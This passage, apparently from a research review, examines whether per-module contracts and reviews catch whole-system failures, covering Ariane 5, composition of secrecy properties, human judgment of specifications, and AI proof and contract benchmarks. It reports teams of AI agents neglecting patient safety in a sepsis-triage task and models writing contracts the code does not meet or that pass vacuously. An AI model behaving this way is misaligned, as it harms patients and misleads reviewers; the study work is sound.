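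The runtime belongs to the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, so proving more theorems about lean-zip would not have revealed this bug. The archive reader was just unverified, and someone could write a contract for it. The lack of memory errors elsewhere is impressive, but it is probably due in part to the Lean language, which rules out many such errors even in programs that no one has proved correct.

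### The Ariane 5 dispute

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996, at a reported cost of half a billion dollars. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose after liftoff on Ariane 5, converted a number called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion caused an error and the unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and shut down at almost the same time.

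The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the three either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this an error in specifying reused software. They argued that the routine should have had a precondition, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. When they asked whether contracts would have prevented the crash, they wrote that "the answer is probably yes". Their main argument was that a competent quality team would have reviewed every call against the precondition and found that Ariane 5 did not meet it.

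Garlington (1997), an engineer of flight-control software, replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that the proposed precondition was wrong. It applied to an integer, but the error occurred while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the rocket would have failed before anything tested the condition. The precondition also allowed any negative number, although one below −32,768 would have caused the same failure.

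Garlington also doubted that the engineers would have written a precondition for an event they considered so improbable. A reviewer would have struggled to check it, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The company that built the unit was not responsible for the whole rocket, and may have lacked the expertise to work out the range of values. He thought a test of the integrated system would have found the problem without any contracts. Meyer (2000) replied online in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel* that the point had never been that using Eiffel alone would have avoided the bug.

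The inquiry partly supports both sides. It found that the specification didn't state the limits of the chosen software design, and that stating them would have helped people notice the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. That is close to what Jézéquel and Meyer wanted. But it also found that nobody appeared to have used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and that the reviews had not fully analysed the software's limits.

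To discharge an assumption, a reviewer needs both the assumption and the relevant facts about the environment. Here the code didn't state the assumption, and the specification left out the trajectory. A correct precondition would have supplied only the assumption. Under strict assume-guarantee reasoning, that might still have been enough, because nobody could have approved the call without obtaining the trajectory. A less strict reviewer could have accepted the engineers' belief that the safety margin was large. So a contract could plausibly have prevented the loss, but the evidence doesn't show that it probably would have. The case better supports a rule that someone must discharge every assumption again when software moves to a new environment.

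### Parts that are safe alone but not together

A better contract might have exposed the mismatch in Ariane 5, but some failures can occur even when every component satisfies a true contract and every assumption holds. The standard example is a breach of secrecy.

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) defines a form of secrecy called noninterference for systems whose inputs completely determine their outputs. Removing all the secret inputs must leave the public outputs unchanged. For less predictable systems, the report uses a broader property, deducibility security, which requires that public observers can never rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs. An earlier paper by one of the report's contributors, *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988), had raised the problem of connecting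 such systems. Two components that each have deducibility security can form a system that lacks it.

Here is a small example. A user gives component A a secret, s, which is 0 or 1. A picks a random bit a, and component B picks a random bit b. They send each other these bits privately and at the same moment, and then each makes a public announcement:

```
component A   announces whether s + a + b is odd or even
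component B   announces whether a + b is odd or even
```

The reviewer of A treats s and b as secret inputs. Because a is random and private, A announces "odd" half the time whatever s and b are, so A reveals nothing about them. The reviewer of B treats a as the secret input, and the random bit b hides it in the same way. Both components pass. The table shows what happens when they are connected:

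| a | b | B announces | A announces if s = 0 | A announces if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Even | Even | Odd |
| 0 | 1 | Odd | Odd | Even |
| 1 | 0 | Odd | Odd | Even |
| 1 | 1 | Even | Even | Odd |

Anyone who hears both announcements learns the secret. If they match, s is 0, and if they differ, s is 1.

The contracts in earlier examples avoid this problem because they describe one run at a time. If every run of A meets its guarantee and every run of B meets its own, then every joint run meets both. Secrecy, however, depends on the whole set of possible runs. Component A keeps s secret because, for any announcement, there are runs with s = 0 and others with s = 1. Connecting B removes some of these runs. Once B announces "even", only the runs where a + b is even remain, and in those A's announcement reveals s.

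Some stronger properties do survive composition. One is restrictiveness, used by Brackin and colleagues, which a system has whenever all its components have it. Whether a property survives can also depend on how the components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a way to connect components so that it survives with feedback too. If B in the example never sent b to A, A would announce only whether s + a is odd or even, and the two announcements together would reveal nothing.

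Timing can leak secrets too. A program with access to a secret could make the processor run faster to signal a 1 and slower to signal a 0, and another program on the same chip could measure the difference. Contracts that describe only the values passing between the two programs would not cover these timing differences.

Shared resources can cause ordinary failures in the same way. If ten modules may each use 200 megabytes, they can all meet their contracts and still exhaust a machine with one gigabyte. This is easier to fix than a leak, because someone can give each module a smaller limit and check that the total fits.

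Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system, and that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that each work as specified. Ariane 5 is partly an example. The Inquiry Board found that the supplier of the reference system was only following its specification when it made the unit stop after any error. That rule was meant for random hardware faults, where switching to a backup makes sense, but a backup doesn't help with a software fault that both units share.

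### Who looks after the whole in a team of AI agents

If every agent in a team checks only its own part, the safety of the finished work may go unchecked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Claude models. In one task, either a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the team, an agent acting as project manager divided the work into eight modules and assigned each to a different agent. These eight agents could not message each other.

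The instructions set two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases required treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one the agents sacrificed. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

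Teams caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 points for Opus 4.1, and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's behavior alone, or in a team on another task, does not reliably predict how its teams will behave.

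Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, adjusted for differences between models, and how much of that improvement these three behaviors explained.

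| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, percentage points | Share of gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 62% |

One of the eight agents, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any module. The project manager wrote the safety document, which set out requirements for the whole system, and shared it with everyone before the work began. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made agents more cautious within their own modules. It didn't lead them to test more or notice more harm.

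The researchers also required a reviewer to approve each module. They tried separate reviewers, agents reviewing each other, and the project manager reviewing everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This is probably the most direct evidence that approving AI work module by module can miss a failure of the whole. But the modules had ordinary written instructions rather than precise contracts, and no verifier checked them.

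Combining the document and the lead was also the most reliable remedy for the recommender, though with Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference in that task. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. In the sepsis analysis, the AI that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

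### How advocates of contracts reply

Advocates can reply that people should add missing clauses, monitor assumptions while the system runs, test across module boundaries, and name an owner for the whole. Each of these deals with some gaps better than others:

| Remedy | Unstated assumptions | False model of the environment | Unpromised behavior | Properties that don't compose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
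| Add the missing clause | Yes, once someone notices them | Only if the new clause is true | Yes, by turning the behavior into a promise | Yes, if a stronger property does compose |
| Monitor at run time | No | Yes, for stated assumptions | No | Time and memory, but not secrecy |
| Test across boundaries | If a test happens to violate them | If tests use realistic conditions | If tests include real callers | Time and memory, but rarely secrecy |
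| Name an owner | If the owner investigates | If the owner investigates | If the owner knows the callers | If the owner can analyse the whole |

Someone has to notice a gap in a contract before they can add a clause to close it. Fonseca and colleagues automated part of this search with a tool that disables random pieces of code and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the missing code probably did something the specification doesn't require. The tool rediscovered IronFleet's gap after an average of 18 attempts when it altered one function, 377 when it altered another, and 8,015 when it altered a third. The same method can expose vacuous contracts written by AI.

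Promising everything that callers rely on would make contracts long and prevent later improvements. Designers can sometimes discourage callers from relying on behavior the contract doesn't promise. For example, Go's designers made the order in which programs read through the language's built-in lookup tables vary, so that programmers don't come to depend on one order.

Run-time monitoring is useful only if the system can respond safely to what it detects. Ariane 5's computers detected the conversion error and shut down, which destroyed the rocket. Checking a precondition in flight would have had the same result if a violation also triggered a shutdown. The Inquiry Board suggested that the computers could have continued to send their best estimates. Monitoring one run cannot detect the leak in the example with A and B, because the leak depends on which other runs were possible.

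Testing has the best record of finding gaps nobody had thought of. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, while testing only the unverified parts and their connections to the rest. Because they designed it after finding those bugs, it might detect a smaller share in a new system. On Ariane 5, the closed-loop tests of the whole flight simulated the reference units in software. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test of the real unit with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

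An owner can make sure somebody does this testing, as the safety lead did in the sepsis experiment. The Ariane inquiry also called for clear authority and responsibility among the companies involved. But an owner who must understand every module takes on the work that local review was supposed to avoid. The safety lead had only eight modules to consider and could learn a lot by running the finished program on patient records. The owner's work could be much harder for a system with thousands of modules, or for a property that tests rarely reveal, such as secrecy.

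## Whether people judge contracts more reliably than code

A verifier can check whether a module meets its contract, but not whether the contract is what the user wanted. *claimcheck* (2026) uses 182 small Dafny programs whose contracts don't match their written descriptions, because someone deliberately altered the description, the contract, or the contract and the code together. Dafny verifies all 182, so a reviewer can find the mismatch only by comparing the contract with the description.

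If a verifier has checked the whole work, a person has to make this comparison only for the whole-system specification, but if people review the modules by hand, they have to make it for every contract. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that once developers stop reviewing AI-written code, formal specifications are the only scalable way to check that it does what the user meant. That works only if people can tell a right specification from a wrong one, and can do so faster than they could judge the code.

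### Reading temporal logic

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Each judged 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic with time limits. They then decided whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. They received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and earned money for correct answers. On average they got 45% right, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

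Participants did worst on specifications that allowed a loss, usually failing to notice that a loss was possible. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For example, a winning plan can satisfy the requirement "blue reaches the flag within 20 steps", but so can a plan in which blue never carries the flag home. Someone reviewing a contract has the same problem, because the contract is adequate only if every implementation that satisfies it would be acceptable.

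People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but their scores varied a lot, and they were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred English translations of the formulas, but the translations didn't significantly improve accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with the specification language Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

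Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied people who already had some training in linear temporal logic. They began the project after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake explaining the logic and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. After a first round to collect questions, they tested students who had taken several lectures and done practical work, and researchers who had used the logic before.

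| Participants | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The 2021 questions were about a panel of colored lights, and the 2022 questions were about a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. Readers often misunderstood this formula:

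```
Red => X(X(X(Red)))
```

X means "in the next state", so the formula means that if the red light is on at the start, it will be on three states later. Many people took it to mean that whenever the red light is on, it will be on three states later, which would need an "always" in front. Across the three groups, formulas of this form accounted for 16 of the 22 reading mistakes in which someone wrongly added or ignored an "always".

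A reviewer who makes this mistake believes the contract guarantees more than it does. For example, a server's contract might seem to guarantee an answer to every request when it covers only a request made at the first moment. Leaving out an "always" was also the most common mistake in writing formulas. If an author left it out and a reviewer mentally added it, they would agree about what the contract means, but the verifier would check something much weaker.

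Students also had trouble with "until". "Red until Green" means that the green light will eventually come on, but about half of the 57 students thought it might never. Some of these problems come from the notation. One tool called the next-state operator `after`, which misled students, and renaming it `next_state` seems to have helped.

### Judging contracts that an AI wrote

Most function contracts are easier to read than temporal logic. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, on postconditions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in ordinary Python for short functions. The participants saw each function's description and code, assumed that the code was correct, and decided whether the postcondition was correct.

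Participants recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. They were equally confident about both kinds, and neither programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted accuracy.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 contracts, 10 of them wrong, and one reviewer judges them at these rates. The reviewer rejects about 5 of the wrong contracts and 23 of the 90 correct ones. About 72 contracts pass, and 5 of those are wrong, so the review reduces the share of wrong contracts from 10% to about 7%. Somebody also has to reconsider the 23 correct contracts that the reviewer rejected.

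The averages hide large differences between functions:

| Function | Recognized the correct postcondition | Recognized the incorrect postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `common`: sorted list of the values that two lists share, without repeats | 92% | 10% |
| `has_close_elements`: whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold | 77% | 18% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 75% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 82% |

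The incorrect postcondition for `has_close_elements` requires that if the function returns true, some pair of numbers i and j with `i != j` differs by less than the threshold. The condition `i != j` was meant to stop the check from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values instead of positions. For the list [2.0, 2.0], the function correctly returns true, but the postcondition fails because it skips the only pair. The postcondition also doesn't restrict when the function may return false.

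A general tendency to approve AI output would explain the first two rows but not `match_parens`, where most people rejected a correct postcondition. In a follow-up, ten more developers thought aloud as they worked. They did better when they could match each clause of the postcondition to a phrase in the description. For `any_int`, for example, they noticed that one version did not require whole numbers. Contracts written clause by clause in the order of the request might therefore be easier to judge, though the study did not test this.

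Kaufman and Murali added AI-written comments to some of the postconditions, but even accurate comments brought no significant improvement. When a comment left out part of the postcondition, people were less accurate than with an accurate comment and more confident than with no comment.

*VibeContract* (Wang, 2026) proposes a workflow that relies on this kind of judgment. An AI system splits a request into tasks and writes a contract for each. Developers lightly check the contracts, which then guide the coding and testing. Wang did not test the proposal on other people. The paper gives one example, in which GPT-5.2 Instant writes a cash machine program in Java. Without contracts, the program could create an account with a negative balance, which the version with contracts prevented.

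Wang checked the account-creation contracts by hand and reported that they were all correct. But one precondition, `this.balance >= 0`, is always true, because in Java `this.balance` is the new account's stored balance, which is zero until the program sets it. The precondition should have tested `balance`, the amount the caller supplies. The generated code tests the right value, so the program behaves properly, but the manual check missed the error in the contract.

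### Concrete examples and plain English

People may find it easier to judge what a program should do in one particular case. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested this with a tool called TiCoder in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. Fifteen programmers each did three tasks. In each task, they were given five short programs, which they could run, and had to say which one, if any, was correct. Four were faulty programs written by an AI model, and the fifth was a correct program from a set of programming exercises.

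Each participant used a different version of the tool for each task. One version showed the five programs. In another, participants first judged whether each of two AI-written test cases should pass, and the tool discarded any program whose behavior didn't match their answers. For example, if a function should accept exactly two lowercase sequences joined by an underscore, participants might judge whether it should accept `"aa_bb_cc"`. In the third version, participants had to supply the expected result themselves.

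| Version | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Accept or reject test cases | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supply the expected results | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and the differences in time were not. Participants found the task less demanding with either kind of test. Part of the gain probably came from participants having only three or four programs left to compare.

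Participants who judged tests for the underscore task rejected both wrong tests they saw. On another task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], starting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had suggested it. A test case amounts to a contract for a single input, so approving a few leaves most of a program's behavior unchecked.

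Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, describe a method that covers the whole program. It translates Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the description can't skip steps as a freely written summary might. An AI model compares this description with the user's request and asks about apparent mismatches. After the user approves the description, a verifier searches for inputs that break the properties stated in it, checking executions only up to a limited length.

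Two programmers examined 394 bugs in programs written by two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and judged that 325 of them were visible in the English descriptions. Most of these were recognizable from the faulty line and a few lines around it, which is encouraging for local review. However, the programmers had already seen the failed tests and error messages. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request had left something out. An AI system that wrote a contract from the same request would have to guess the same missing detail.

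The method raised the share of programs passing all their tests from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and type of task. In these large trials, an AI model played the user and could consult a correct solution. Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, four of them inexperienced programmers. Participants rated the method above three others, including TiCoder, for finding problems and understanding the code, but it slowed them down on short tasks.

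With GPT-5.4, the method required roughly 9 questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task, or about one for every four lines of code in both. The user's work therefore grew in proportion to the length of the code. The descriptions also come from the code, so the user still has to supply the intent.

### Comparison with reading code

Programmers who used TiCoder without tests, and so judged the code directly, were right 40% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. These were exercises for beginners, and larger changes are probably harder to judge. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* links the size of a change to the defects that reviewers find, but doesn't give the share they miss at each size, which a comparison with contracts needs.

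The accuracy figures for code and contracts can't be compared directly, because choosing among five programs is harder than answering yes or no. Participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment took an average of 134 seconds to judge each postcondition, while the unaided TiCoder group spent about 66 seconds per program. But Kaufman and Murali's participants had to read the function as well as its postcondition, so the difference doesn't show that contracts are slower to read.

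These experiments may understate the value of contracts because the functions were only a few lines long. Under the cost formula, contracts save work when a ten-line contract replaces a 200-line body, but nobody in these studies had a body that long to skip. Kaufman and Murali cite a more favorable experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which notes containing formally verified assertions improved people's understanding of programs.

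The studies therefore don't support the claim that people judge contracts more reliably than code. They suggest that a person's approval of a formal contract is weak evidence that the contract is right, even when that person is a confident expert. If AI systems have to supply contracts, they should probably also supply concrete examples for the reviewer to accept or reject.

### An experiment that would settle the question

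None of these experiments gave the same reviewers the same AI work with and without contracts. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) came closest. AI agents did ten small programming tasks, either from an ordinary request or from a document that set out the task, the files they could change and the evidence they had to report. This document is a contract with the agent and doesn't state preconditions or postconditions for the code. Reviewers who didn't know which instructions the agent had received rated the evidence 3.9 out of 5 for ordinary requests and 4.7 for contracts.

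The reviewers were AI models, though, and all the work they reviewed was correct. They accepted 86% of the work from ordinary requests and 93% from contracts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schmalbach can't tell whether better reports would also make reviewers accept more faulty work. The incomplete comments in Kaufman and Murali's experiment suggest that this could happen.

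A better experiment would use professional reviewers and changes written by current AI systems, with three conditions: code alone, code with AI-written contracts, and contracts alone after a verifier has checked the function bodies against them. Each reviewer would see different changes in each condition, since they would remember any change they had already reviewed. The researchers would rotate the changes across reviewers so that every change appeared in all three conditions.

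Some changes would be correct. The rest would include code that breaks a correct contract, code that meets a wrong one, and modules whose contracts don't fit together. In the third condition, the verifier would already have removed the first kind of fault. The changes should range from about 100 to 10,000 lines, because the case for contracts depends on how review time and accuracy change with size. The researchers would record faults found, false alarms, review time and confidence.

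Forty reviewers who each judged five faulty changes per condition would provide 200 judgments per condition. If the judgments were roughly independent, that would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of faults found, though comparing results across code changes of different sizes would take more judgments. Contracts would save expert time if reviewers who used them found at least as many faults as reviewers without them, and if their review time grew more slowly than the size of the code. But if they were faster only because they approved more faulty work, contracts would make review worse.

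## Whether AI systems write contracts that fit together and mean something

If people often approve wrong contracts, it matters a lot how good the contracts are before anyone reviews them. In the temperature program, an AI system might have to prove that the body of `worst_error` meets a contract somebody else wrote, write a contract for `abs` strong enough for `worst_error` to use, or write the contract of `report`, which states what the user wants from the whole program.

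A verifier catches a faulty proof or a contract for `abs` that is too weak. But if the contract for `report` leaves out something the user wanted, every check can still pass.

### Proving code against a supplied contract

AI systems have improved quickly at writing proofs. In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) removed the loop invariants and other hints that Dafny needs from more than 750 verified programs, left the contracts in place, and asked models to restore the hints. The best model succeeded on 68% of the programs. A retest with newer models reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

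In June 2026, Breen, Letson and colleagues reported 92.7% in *AxDafny* with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their system sends Dafny's error messages back to the model and lets it try again up to 20 times. A single attempt by the same model succeeded on only 68.5%, so much of the improvement came from the feedback. They also tested the system on 250 programming contest problems, where it had to write both the code and the proof. It verified 56.4% of them, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the 50 hardest problems, it verified 28%.

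Most of these programs are short exercises. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight real software projects in Rust, including an operating system and a storage system. Human experts wrote the specifications, which average 498 lines per task. The table shows how often each model succeeded with a general-purpose coding agent.

| Model | All 849 tasks | 460 tasks, lemmas supplied | Same 460 tasks, no lemmas |
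|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 17% | Not reported | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 64% | Not reported | Not tested |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50% | Not reported | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 81% | 71% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 94% | 92% | 87% |

Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from one project that was not yet public when the experiments began, so memorization doesn't explain the result. In an operating-system project, models also finished 33 proofs that human experts had left incomplete.

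The last two columns are the most relevant to modular work. For 460 of the tasks, human experts had divided the proof into lemmas. In the standard version of the test, the model is given the lemmas' statements but not their proofs. In the harder version, it has to divide the proof itself. Opus 4.5 still succeeded on 87%, but at an average cost of $52 per task, up from about $14 in the standard version. On the hardest project, which manages software running on many machines, it completed only 41% of the tasks without lemmas.

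Many of the proofs in that project need an invariant stronger than the property being proved, much like the auxiliary assertions that circular rules require. Sonnet 4.5 also had difficulty when a project deliberately hid the body of a definition. It tended to keep trying to read the body, although the lemmas about the definition were enough and local review would have let it skip that code.

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short problems in Lean, covers the entire process. An AI system reads a description in English, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to one written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the human-written specification. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems completed one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeats the test with three coding agents. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed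 up to 59 problems by the same rule, though it had better tools and more time.

The agents would have scored higher if the benchmark had contained fewer mistakes. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 human-written specifications arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. On 78 problems with sound specifications and no other defects, Claude Code proved its program correct for 90%, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 did so for 92%. When Claude Code could work from its own specifications, it succeeded on 96% of the problems that were possible to solve. That figure is less reliable because the agent itself judged whether its specifications matched the descriptions, although the researchers inspected its work.

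By 2026, AI systems could prove the correctness of most short programs and many functions in real systems if someone supplied a sound contract. Yang and colleagues caution that they have no evidence that models are good at turning a whole project's goal into the right contract for each function.

### One missing guarantee

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested part of that ability in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 400 Dafny programs, each with two to five functions. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain in which each one's output is the next one's input. The other 100 have more complicated dependency graphs without cycles. The researchers removed the contracts, and models had to write new ones that would let Dafny verify the complete program.

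Models verified over 58% of programs on earlier benchmarks of single functions. On the chains in DafnyCOMP, the best model verified 2% with eight attempts at each program, and most verified less than 1%.

One of the researchers' examples is a function that adds up the digits of a number. The version below passes its result to a square-root function, which stands in for any function that can't accept a negative number:

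```
digit_sum(n)
  requires  n is at least 0
  ensures   result is at least 0
  changes   nothing

    rest := n;  sum := 0
    while rest > 0
        sum := sum + last digit of rest
        remove the last digit of rest
    return sum

square_root(m)
  requires  m is at least 0
  ensures   result is the largest whole number whose square is at most m
  changes   nothing

root_of_digits(n)
  requires  n is at least 0
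  ensures   result is at least 0
  changes   nothing

    s := digit_sum(n)
    return square_root(s)
```

For n = 97, the digits add up to 16 and the final result is 4. Suppose a model writes the contract of `digit_sum` without the guarantee that the result is at least 0. The body of `digit_sum` still passes its check, since there is less to prove, and so does the body of `square_root`. The program also still runs correctly on every permitted input. But the contract alone would allow s to be -5, so Dafny rejects the call to `square_root` when it checks `root_of_digits`.

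The fix is to add one line to the contract and a loop invariant that `sum` is never negative, which holds because each digit is between 0 and 9. The contract line is easy to leave out because it seems too obvious to mention, and a writer has to look at the caller of `digit_sum` to see that the proof depends on it.

### How much DafnyCOMP shows

In a preprint from September 2025, Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures by cause. About 39% involved contracts that didn't carry the necessary facts from one function to another, as in the digit-sum example. In another 22%, the code contradicted the annotations, and one model wrote an assertion that 0 is at least 1. About 14% came from faulty induction, such as a loop invariant that the loop doesn't preserve. The other 25% had various causes, such as time limits. So fewer than half of the failures were clearly about how contracts fit together.

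The 58% and 2% scores also come from different tasks. DafnyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, supplies the contracts and removes only the hints, while DafnyCOMP removes the contracts. In the example on the *Local Success Does Not Compose* website, the loop invariants are missing too. A fairer comparison would remove the contracts from single functions as well.

The preprint's figures differ from those in the published paper. It covers only the 300 chains, and its best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, verified 7% with eight attempts. It reports an average of 3.69% across models, but the results in its table average about 1.3%. The published figures are preferable. Both sets of results are old by now, since the preprint tested models from 2024 and 2025.

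Xu and colleagues concluded in the preprint that the failures reflect a limit of the models' architecture, but the way they built the benchmark makes this doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the original Python programs into Dafny, contracts included. It worked on one fragment at a time, with verifier feedback and up to ten rounds of revision, and 564 of 1,200 attempts produced a verified program. When the same model had to restore the contracts for 300 of these programs, it succeeded on 3.3% with eight attempts. The translation was easier in one respect, because the model could adjust the code to suit the contracts. Still, the model was able to write hundreds of sets of contracts that fit together. It probably needed to see which checks failed. The published paper reports that the difficulty persisted when models could use more computing power during the test, so additional attempts alone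 were not enough.

### Starting from what the callers need

Some later systems give the model this kind of feedback. *CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a property that the complete C program must satisfy. As in PolyVer, a language model then proposes a contract for each function, and a program checker tests both the complete program and the individual functions.

The model strengthens the contracts if the check of the complete program fails, and weakens a function's contract if that function fails its own check. In the digit-sum example, the model would add the missing guarantee after the call to `square_root` is rejected. The contracts only have to be strong enough to prove the original property, which also helps keep them short.

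The researchers tested ConVer with Qwen3.5-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, none of which was among the strongest models of 2026. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the three.

| Programs | Verified |
|---|---|
| 45 C exercises, typically under 100 lines | 82–96% |
| 11 programs with difficult loops or recursion | 55–64% |
| 6 routines from software that reads security certificates | 33–50% |
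| 24 programs of about 2,000 to 4,300 lines | 46–62% |

Almost all the successes on the short exercises needed only one round. The checker verified 42% of the longest programs without any contracts, so contracts helped, but not enormously. The model that did best on those programs also did best on the short exercises, and Pirzada and colleagues concluded that the quality of the contracts, rather than the power of the checker, was limiting the results. In four or five of the failures, the complete program passed but some function couldn't meet its contract, because the model had written guarantees that were convenient for the callers but that the code didn't deliver.

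Another system, SkillForge, writes both the contract and the code from an English description. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *SKILLFORGE* that, with GPT-5.5, it produced verified Dafny code for 91.6% of 178 tasks. For 86.5% of the tasks, the result was also equivalent to a reference solution. In the other nine verified cases, Dafny accepted a result that was not equivalent to the reference. Each task asks for a single function, method, predicate or lemma, so the result is weak evidence of whether contracts fit together. The paper's reference list also includes many unrelated works on subjects such as advertising design and mobile networks, which is a reason to treat its figures with some caution.

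Libraries are harder because their callers may not exist yet. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a linked-list library in C. The contract for adding an entry guaranteed only that the result is some list, and the code provably met it. Suppose a caller creates a list, adds two entries, removes one and then calls the length function, which requires the number of entries to fit in a C integer. The one remaining entry meets that requirement, but the contracts don't limit the list's length, so nobody can prove that the last call is allowed. A stronger contract guarantees that the new list is the old one with the new value at the front. With a similar contract for removal, a proof can track the number of entries.

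The Accord system first works from the callers down to the functions they use, recording in ordinary language what each caller needs. If a library has no callers, a language model describes the sequences of calls the library should permit and what each call must leave in place for the next. People review these descriptions before the system turns them into formal contracts and proofs. A failed proof can lead to a change in the contract.

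Accord proved memory safety for all 259 functions that the researchers selected from seven C codebases, which included parts of a cryptographic library used in industry. It proved that functions return the right results in only two of the seven codebases. The proofs also rely on assumptions that the researchers list. Human review took from about 10 minutes to 8 hours per codebase. In one codebase, a reviewer found that a contract's restriction on the order of calls hid a bug that made the code read beyond the end of its memory. The library's developers have since fixed it.

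These results show that AI systems can write contracts that fit together when failed checks guide the revisions. They don't show how current models would score on DafnyCOMP, because they come from other tests. A contract written for one function alone still tends to leave out facts its callers need, as DafnyCOMP showed. The success rates in ConVer's tests suggest that low-level memory operations and long programs remain difficult, at least for smaller models.

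### Contracts that guarantee too little

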